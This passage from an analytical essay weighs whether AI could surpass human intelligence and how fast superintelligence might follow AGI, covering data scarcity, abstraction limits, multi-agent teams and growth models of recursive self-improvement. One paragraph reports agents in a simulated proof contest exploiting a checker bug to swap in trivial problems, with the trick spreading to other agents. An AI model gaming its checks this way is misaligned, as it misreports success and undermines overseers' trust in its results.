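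Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result does not put the limit at the human level. A pretrained model may produce, once in a thousand attempts, a line of reasoning that no person has written. AlphaZero's random first version could, in principle, have produced any legal game, including every one it later played, but training still improved its play. Training can keep improving a model as long as each round makes further successes likely enough to learn from. Yue and colleagues' evidence also comes from 2025 or earlier. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, much of them reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have since begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

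### What happens when the text runs out?

Another problem with pretraining is that models are growing faster than the supply of new human text. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch estimated that developers would exhaust the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Video and audio will last longer, but people can't produce them fast enough to keep up either.

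The obvious remedy for a shortage of human data is to train models on text that other models wrote, but doing this naively makes them worse. Each model slightly under-represents rare material, the next model learns from that output, and after several rounds much of the variety is gone. Genewein and colleagues think developers can avoid this by using extra computation to improve the generated text before training on it. For instance, a model might attempt a proof a hundred times, and only the attempts that pass a checker would become training data. This resembles AlphaZero's loop of search and learning. They also point to simulations, which can supply more data as computing power grows, and conclude that the shortage could slow progress without stopping it.

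In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, with measured results such as exam scores or a person's heart rate as rewards. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They argue that measured results avoid a ceiling that human ratings impose, because an agent can't discover strategies that its human judges fail to appreciate if those judges score its actions before seeing the results.

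A shortage of data would be a poor reason to expect AI to stop at the human level in particular. It would slow progress from whatever level AI had reached when the data ran out, which might be below people in some fields and far above them in others.

### The abstraction barrier

Proofs and chess games use concepts that people already have. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind suspects that AI trained on human work can combine human concepts very well but cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw experience. He and his co-authors call this hypothesis the abstraction barrier.

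In a thought experiment, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with all its science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If that is right, the rapid rise in benchmark scores reflects mastery of what people have already worked out, and progress might slow sharply once little of that is left to learn.

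The comparison is unfair, however, because no seventeenth-century person could have reached general relativity either. Physicists needed more than two centuries, with telescopes, laboratories and each other's papers. Failing to get there in one go would not show that the model was less inventive than a person. A fairer test would be whether it could take the next step, as Newton did with Kepler's laws.

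Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, thinks the difficulty lies in that single step. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes deduction and induction from abduction, the leap to a new assumption that would explain a surprising fact. For example, Einstein imagined a person in free fall who no longer feels gravity, and concluded from such thought experiments that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable from the inside. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy thinks language models can't do this because Einstein's insight came from imagining a physical sensation, and they have no sensations to draw on.

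Researchers could in principle run a version of the experiment, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text that might be used for it. Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training text, because it can enter through a modern preface or a misdated scan. The model's developers therefore tested for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cut-off means later text got in. Far less writing survives from before 1913 than modern models train on, and less still from before Newton, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training text.

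Lerchner's own argument for the barrier is philosophical. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that computation exists only relative to an experiencing agent who divides continuous physical reality into symbols. The paper is about consciousness, and most replies to it, including *Computation enables action*, focus on that too. For the argument to establish the barrier, it must also be true that only a conscious being can find useful new concepts. Someone could accept everything Lerchner says about experience and still think an unconscious process might find a better way to divide up the data.

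Chess offers some evidence that AI can find ideas people haven't. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted strategic ideas from AlphaZero that were not apparent in human games, and four grandmasters who studied examples became better at finding the right moves in positions where those ideas applied. Lerchner could reply that people had already represented chess in symbols, whereas nature does not come already described that way.

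Models can also state facts that were missing from their training data. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties and to propose changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity. They counted an output as a discovery only if it exactly matched an entry in data newer than the model's knowledge cut-off. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

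The explanation uses an old statistical result. If 20 per cent of the observations in a large sample are of things seen exactly once, the next observation has roughly a 20 per cent chance of being something new. A model that has learned this pattern well gives about that much probability to statements it has never seen. Some of these statements are true, but many are false. If g is the average chance that a plausible new statement from the model is true, the model makes g/(1 − g) discoveries for each plausible falsehood. That is one discovery for every falsehood when g is 0.5, and one for every nine falsehoods when g is 0.1.

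These discoveries show that models can go beyond their data, but because they use existing notation, they don't show that models can invent concepts. The same is true of a result that OpenAI's models helped four physicists obtain in early 2026 about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei together. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Andrew Strominger chose a problem that his collaborators had failed to solve but that was clear enough to pose to an AI. One model proposed the answer, and another proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger said that without AI, his team might have found the answer the next day or never.

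Even if the barrier is real, it also doesn't mean that AI in general would stop at the human level. Genewein and colleagues point out that many copies of a system working together could still far exceed people even if no single copy did. They also suggest that systems might get past the barrier by learning from sensors and experiments, although faster computers don't speed up the chemical reactions or organisms being studied.

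### When nobody can check the answer

A model that produces nine falsehoods for every discovery is still valuable if its claims are easy to check. The physicists spent a week checking the gluon solution's calculations by hand. A program can check mathematics written in a formal language much faster, which is one reason AI has advanced so quickly there.

Elsewhere it can be hard to tell whether an answer is good, especially when the system knows more than its examiners. Examiners already face this problem in physics. iXBT's *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model that autumn, solved 49. The examiners first marked several of its correct answers wrong, then found that the errors were in their own solutions. The News International's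 *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that a group led by Yale researchers rechecked 250 answers that had been marked wrong on physics benchmarks and found that only 12 were real physics errors by the models. If developers had used those answer keys as rewards, they would have trained their models to repeat the examiners' mistakes.

Automatic checkers can fail too, because a model under strong pressure to score well may find a flaw in the checker instead of a solution. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they could not stop the cheating. Genewein and colleagues say there is still no reliable way to measure general ability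 above the human level, and that this could stall further improvement.

When there is no agreed test for a result, experts may take years to judge it, and developers can't use their judgment as a training reward while they still disagree. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page approach to quantum gravity that he had developed with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that one physicist pointed to problems the AI had introduced and that the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a publicity stunt.

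So the argument from human data has little force in games, programming, formal mathematics and anything else that a computer can simulate or check accurately. It still has some force in fiction, legal strategy, management and the choice of research questions, where the only quick test of quality is someone's opinion. Even there, AI could surpass both the average person and the experts who judge its work. Editors, for example, can recognise novels better than any they could write, so a model trained on their judgements could improve until they can no longer tell which of two drafts is better. Real outcomes such as a company's profits could in principle take it further, but they arrive slowly and depend on much besides the quality of the advice. A limit of this kind would leave AI far ahead of people in some fields and near them in others, whereas the first claim requires a limit in every field.

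## Is human intelligence near the limit of what machines can reach?

Some arguments for a ceiling on AI would apply to any machine, however it learned. One is that human intelligence is already close to the best possible, so even an ideal learner with unlimited experience would be little smarter than a person. Another is that even if machines could think better than people, this would achieve little, because experiments and construction take time no matter who plans them.

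### Kelly and Chollet on the shape of intelligence

Kevin Kelly (2017), the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called superhuman AI a myth. He denied that intelligence is a single scale, since nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are much weaker than ours. Kelly also thinks minds face engineering trade-offs, so one built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He expects many kinds of AI to beat people at particular things, but none to beat them at everything.

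Kelly's argument does little to support a forecast of AGI that stays at the human level, because he thinks that neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) also doubt that human intelligence is general.

Kelly's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premise. We can see that an adult exceeds a toddler in nearly every mental ability without putting the two on a single scale. Trade-offs do constrain a single network of fixed size, but an agent can call on specialised programs, such as a calculator or a chess engine, and then it only has to choose when to use them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper from 2026, also rejects the single scale but concludes instead that we should expect even the most capable AI to fail sometimes at tasks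 that look obvious, and that those failures alone would not show that it lacked outstanding general intelligence.

Kelly also argues that nothing physical is infinite. Speed and temperature have limits, so intelligence presumably has one, and he asks why people could not already be at the maximum. But the existence of a limit doesn't show that it is near human level. The speed of light, the limit on speed, is more than 20 million times that of the fastest sprinter. Kelly admits he could be wrong and puts the chance of superhuman AI above zero. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from a Princeton research centre, found his essay unconvincing and considered it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours.

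Chollet published a different objection in the same year. According to the summary Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. He considers the environment the bottleneck, so he expects that a better brain in the same environment would achieve little more. His main evidence, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), is that people with an IQ of 170 seem no more likely to make a great scientific impact than people with an IQ of 130.

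People with IQs above 170 are too rare for this to be good evidence. On the usual scale, they would be about one person in 650,000, compared with about one in 44 for IQs above 130, and ordinary tests cannot reliably measure scores that high. Both groups also have human brains of similar size and speed. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) compares species instead. Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control of the environment, and the reply calls this "A good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee."

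Culture explains part of that difference, as Chollet would argue. A person raised alone in a forest would not build a radio. But chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to build one either, so the brain must matter too. An AI would also benefit from human culture, since it can already read much of what people have written down.

In a more recent post, which Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet compares intelligence to the roundness of a ball. By intelligence he means the efficiency of learning, which he says has an upper bound, just as a ball that is nearly round changes little with further polishing. He expects machines to have better memory and speed, but thinks people can get most of the same benefit from notebooks, databases and computers.

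Towell accepts that people learn very efficiently but disputes the part about tools. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a handful of them at once. If a pattern depends on interactions among hundreds of variables, looking them up a few at a time may never reveal it. Towell's example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Biologists with supercomputers had worked on that problem for decades. AlphaFold is a narrow program that learned from structures biologists had determined by experiment, so it isn't evidence about general intelligence, but it does show that a human with ordinary tools is not always near the limit. People learn from far less data than today's language models, but that doesn't mean their learning efficiency is near the optimum.

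### The limits that do apply

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that puts all agents on one scale, from the simplest program to the best possible one. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, each with its own rules and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that needs 20 bits about a millionth. By this measure, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well across many different environments.

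The highest possible score on the scale belongs by definition to a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and plans accordingly. No computer could run it, but programs can approximate it, and with suitable methods they improve as they get more computing power. Nothing in the formula makes the human score a special point below the maximum.

The measure is only a partial answer to Kelly, because someone still had to choose the weights. An average over every computable world may be a poor guide to success in this one, and nobody can calculate the score exactly. The measure also doesn't show that progress past the human level would take little computing power. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, point out that steady gains from brute-force approximations of AIXI would require computing power to grow very rapidly.

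Fox (2024) writes in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine, however intelligent, could break the laws of physics or compute something that no Turing machine can compute. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, but even it cannot decide, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. Fox thinks the two limits amount to the same one because, as far as physicists know, a Turing machine could simulate any physical process. The same limits apply to people, since they are physical systems too.

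The brain is not at the physical limit of computation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is known as Landauer's limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that limit. A common rough estimate is that matching the brain would take 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 7,000 times as many operations on 20 watts, and a data centre can draw as much power as 50 million brains. More computing does not produce proportionally more intelligence, but the brain also evolved under biological constraints. It had to be small enough for birth and run on food, and its nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second at most.

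Mathematical limits are a poor guide to whether machines can surpass human intelligence. Perfect chess would require a search too large for any computer, but chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without playing perfectly. Genewein and colleagues note more generally that proofs of a problem's difficulty often concern the worst case or the exact answer, and that a good approximation may require far less computation.

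### When the world is slower than the thinker

Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no amount of thinking about existing papers will reveal how cells age, because that takes experiments, and cells can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise still need a particle collider. Simulations help pick out promising ideas, but they run faster than the processes they model only because they leave something out.

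Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, updated the argument in an October 2026 Korea Times article, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*. He accepts that AI has transformed mathematics and coding, where feedback is fast and clear, but expects it to do much less in fields where results take years. His example is the atomic bomb. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 per cent went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium. But cost is a poor measure of how much thinking mattered, because scientists and engineers also had to design those plants.

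How much this slows a project depends on how its time divides. If a share f of the time cannot be shortened and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a task that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can go. Computer engineers apply it to programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. Suppose a ten-year project spends 10 per cent of its time waiting for real-world experiments. If AI does the other nine years of work 100 times faster, that work takes 33 days and the whole project takes about 13 months, making it 9.2 times faster. If AI does the work 1,000 times faster, the project is 9.9 times faster. Even if the work took no time, the year of experiments would remain, so the project could never be more than ten times faster. If experiments took up half the original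 ten years, the maximum would be two times faster.

The calculation assumes that a smarter researcher needs the same experiments. With better planning, six months of experiments might be enough, and the maximum would rise to 20. Mukunda's own account of the invention of the aeroplane suggests that planning matters. Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his machine fell into the Potomac. The Wrights got more out of cheaper experiments. They tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and understood that a pilot would have to correct the aircraft constantly.

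Even a severe bottleneck mostly limits what an intelligent system can accomplish rather than how intelligent it is. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economist Noah Smith writes that machines smarter than people are already here and that the world remains much the same. He contrasts explanations based on frictions such as governance with the idea that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Neither would prevent AI from being smarter than people. A shortage of experiments could directly limit AI's abilities only if AI needed experiments to improve, as it might in biology or in making better chips.

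### If each AI stayed at the human level

Genewein and colleagues argue that even if single systems leveled off at the human level, perhaps because of the abstraction barrier, AI as a whole would still go further because computers have advantages over brains.

Speed is the simplest advantage a machine could have over people. A system that matched an office worker but ran 50 times faster would finish a 2,000-hour working year in 40 hours. It could also take in information much faster. In 2018 a memory champion memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. Today's models can read several books in 13 seconds, and they can keep far more of the text available while they work than a person can.

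Raising and training a human engineer takes more than 20 years, and the next one has to start from the beginning. Once developers have one AI engineer, they can copy it, including whatever it has learned on the job, and pause or delete the copies when the work is done. Copies with the same design can also pool their experience. If each calculates how the numbers that determine its behavior should change after a different task, developers can average the changes and apply them to all the copies. Current agents mostly don't pool experience this way while they work, though they can leave notes for one another.

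The number of copies could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better chips multiply computing power per dollar by 1.5, spending on chips grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a company that could run 10,000 copies of its first human-level system could run 10 million three years later, a thousandfold increase. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still multiply the number by about 91 over the same period. However, developers would probably use much of the new capacity for training and for larger models, so the actual number of copies could be much lower.

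Ten million people of median ability can't do everything one genius can. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after advice from strong young players. Large numbers help most when people can divide the work, as in searching archives or testing a thousand possible drugs. They help less when the work depends on one person seeing something the others can't. So if AI plateaued at the level of the median person, a collective of copies would be much weaker than the same number of copies at the level of the best experts.

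People also work in groups, so the fair comparison is between groups of people and groups of AI systems. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) makes this case, citing studies in which groups outperform even their most capable member when the members have different perspectives and coordinate well. It describes AI systems as working in isolation, which is no longer true of agents that divide tasks and exchange messages. Researchers have begun to measure whether such groups do better than a single agent.

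### Do groups of agents beat a single agent?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues from Google and MIT compared single AI agents with teams of agents across 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving both the same tools and the same limit on text. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored about 81 per cent higher than a single agent, because its members could look into revenue, costs and the market at the same time. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Each step in that task changes what the next one can use, so dividing the work mainly adds messages and misunderstandings.

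By the researchers' measure, agents that worked separately without checking each other amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator reviewed the work. Teams generally stopped helping once a single agent could score about 45 per cent on its own. This suggests that teams will help less with today's tasks as individual agents improve, but it doesn't rule out that they could help with problems too large for any one agent.

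Anthropic reported a larger benefit in June 2025. On its internal test of research tasks, a lead agent that delegated work to several helper agents outperformed a single agent by 90 per cent. But such systems used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, and on a related web-search test, the amount of text alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from doing more work, and a single agent given more time might partly match it.

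An experiment by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, published in February 2026, shows both results in one project. He had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The copies worked well in parallel while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. When they moved on to compiling the Linux operating system's core as one large job, every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 copies were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, selected at random for each copy, so that the copies ran into different bugs.

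### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model share their training data and any misconceptions in it. When one copy disagrees with the others, the cause is often only the random choice among likely words. Asking it again produces another sample from the same distribution, whereas a second human expert would bring a different education and career.

Averaging the answers of several copies of an AI system helps less when their errors are correlated. If n copies each estimate a quantity, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With r at 0.3, ten copies are equivalent to 2.7 independent estimates and a thousand to only 3.3, so adding more would bring almost no improvement.

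Using models from different companies has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would agree about a third of the time. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

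Shared mistakes matter less where a computer can check the work, since one correct proof among a thousand attempts is enough. But when the copies judge a business plan, they may all approve it for the same bad reason. The case for superhuman collectives is therefore much stronger for work that agents can divide and check than for work that depends on judgement.

Developers could make the copies differ by training some as specialists on different data and copying each as needed. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation in current groups is often superficial, because the members are usually one general model with different instructions, and that most of the gains come from working in parallel. They consider it an open question how much more a group of near-identical models can do than one of them alone.

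## How soon would superintelligence follow AGI?

People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually argue that AI research is intellectual work, so machines that can do it could build better machines. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made this argument in 1965. Marcus reproduces the passage in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

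Good started with a machine already far above people, so his argument doesn't say how long it takes to get there from AGI. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in that interval in 2010, with three premises:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is, AI that exceeds the most intelligent people will follow soon after.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers used "soon" to mean within decades. He also made every premise conditional on no disaster, decision to stop, or other obstacle intervening.

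He supports the second premise by saying that developers will probably reach the human level by a method they can extend. Parents already produce human-level intelligence, but they can't get a superhuman child by doing more of the same. Developers who train a model can add computing power or improve the algorithm, and nothing obvious stops them from doing it again the next year.

For the third premise, Chalmers also assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can therefore make its successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, the 25th generation is almost eleven times as capable as the starting point. But if each improvement is only half the size of the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), capability levels off about 21 per cent above the starting point, even though every machine still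 designs a better one, as Good said it would. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticized the argument that self-improvement will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks such a strong claim needs very good evidence, and that Chalmers offers little for proportionality beyond cases such as Turing, who was far better than an average person at designing machines. These cases cover a small range of intelligence near our own.

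Thorstad's main positive reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He adds that bottlenecks limit how much research can speed up, and that chips and energy are finite. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings.

Whether progress in chess is linear depends on the unit. In the usual rating system, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so a player who gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say whether progress in it is linear.

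A more general reply is that superintelligence doesn't require endless acceleration. Genewein and colleagues accept that in finite systems, frictions usually turn explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows at what point progress from automated AI research would start to slow. If it slowed only after reaching superintelligence, Thorstad could be right about the singularity and superintelligence could still follow AGI quickly. His objection about ideas is the hardest to answer in general terms, because the answer depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

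### A simple growth model

Economists who study this question use a model with one main unknown. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of computers can do, and let S be all the research effort put into that software so far. Then

A = S^r

where r measures how well research pays off. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes it only 1.41 times as efficient.

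Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each time efficiency doubles, the same computers do research twice as fast. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). So each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the one before. With r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research at twice the speed, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, it needs four times as much research at twice the speed and takes twice as long.

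The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | About 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | About 12 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | About 20 months |

Mathematically, r = 1 separates an explosion from a fizzle. Above 1, the model reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time, so it must stop being realistic at some point. Over the next decade or two, though, the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 matters less than the difference between 0.5 and 0.8. In the model, at r = 0.8 each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in twelve years without any new chips. We can't calculate the time between AGI and superintelligence from the model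 alone, because nobody knows how many doublings separate them.

### How large is r?

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. They found that keeping chip density doubling at the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad cites this as evidence against an explosion, but it can't settle the matter alone, because ideas can get harder to find whether r is high or low. Over that period, density doubled roughly 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore still produced around five doublings of density, which means an r of around 5, even though research had become much harder. For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives an r of only about a third.

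For AI software, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought in 2025 used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that r is about 1. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces AI that speeds it up further. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs, and they take both staff and computing power for experiments to be tripling every year. One study they cite found that efficiency also triples every year, which makes r equal to 1.

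They also list a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With the same inputs, that would make r about 2.1. The gap in the table between five years and less than 20 months comes entirely from which estimate of past progress one accepts.

### Do experiments need more computers?

The simple model leaves out experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models. In 2024, about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. A million automated researchers with the same computers as before might spend much of their time waiting to use them.

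Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on what leading AI companies spent as the prices of the two changed. Extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

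More efficient software would relieve a shortage of computing power by letting each experiment use less of it, but only if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that they are only partly a good guide. They estimated that progress in pretraining algorithms made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year but the largest about 2.5 times, so some improvements matter only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's ability only until it has too few training computers to exploit them, and then progress stops. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their computing power was growing. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

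### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

AI already does much of the work of building AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by 2026, compared with less than 5 per cent before its coding agent came out, and that code output per person rose eightfold. Those figures were first published in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to having agents edit entire files. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since agents tend to write more than they need to. *When AI builds itself* also tests whether the model made better research decisions than Anthropic's own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that a Claude model did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

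Spending at OpenAI also suggests that researchers find agents useful. On a chart that Willison (2026) discussed, the median researcher's daily use of agent computing rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August.

In September Anthropic said that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. At that point it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its models' progress. Its safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold.

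That finding is now out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not grown faster than before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made the models improve about 1.8 times as fast as before.

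Earlier estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi traces them from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model to about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 in METR's report. Part of the increase comes from METR's access to results for unreleased models. Zvi grants that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

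The result also depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

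On November 9 Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet its threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

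Doubling the pace of progress would cut a ten-year gap between AGI and superintelligence to five years. For the gap to shrink to months, each improvement would have to make the next one come sooner, without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If r is 1, progress can keep its speed without more people or computers only if those seven points also triple research effort. Each point must therefore raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent.

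To see how close AI is to this, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave researchers no help and used a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point is rising.

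Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. Much of this disagreement could come from different estimates of how much AI raises researchers' productivity. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point, about three and a half to seven times too weak to sustain the loop.

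More recent polls suggest otherwise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model in October said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At the threshold rate of 15 per cent a point, productivity doubles in about five points. The loop would therefore have passed the threshold if the answers were accurate and the newer model scored less than five points higher than Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

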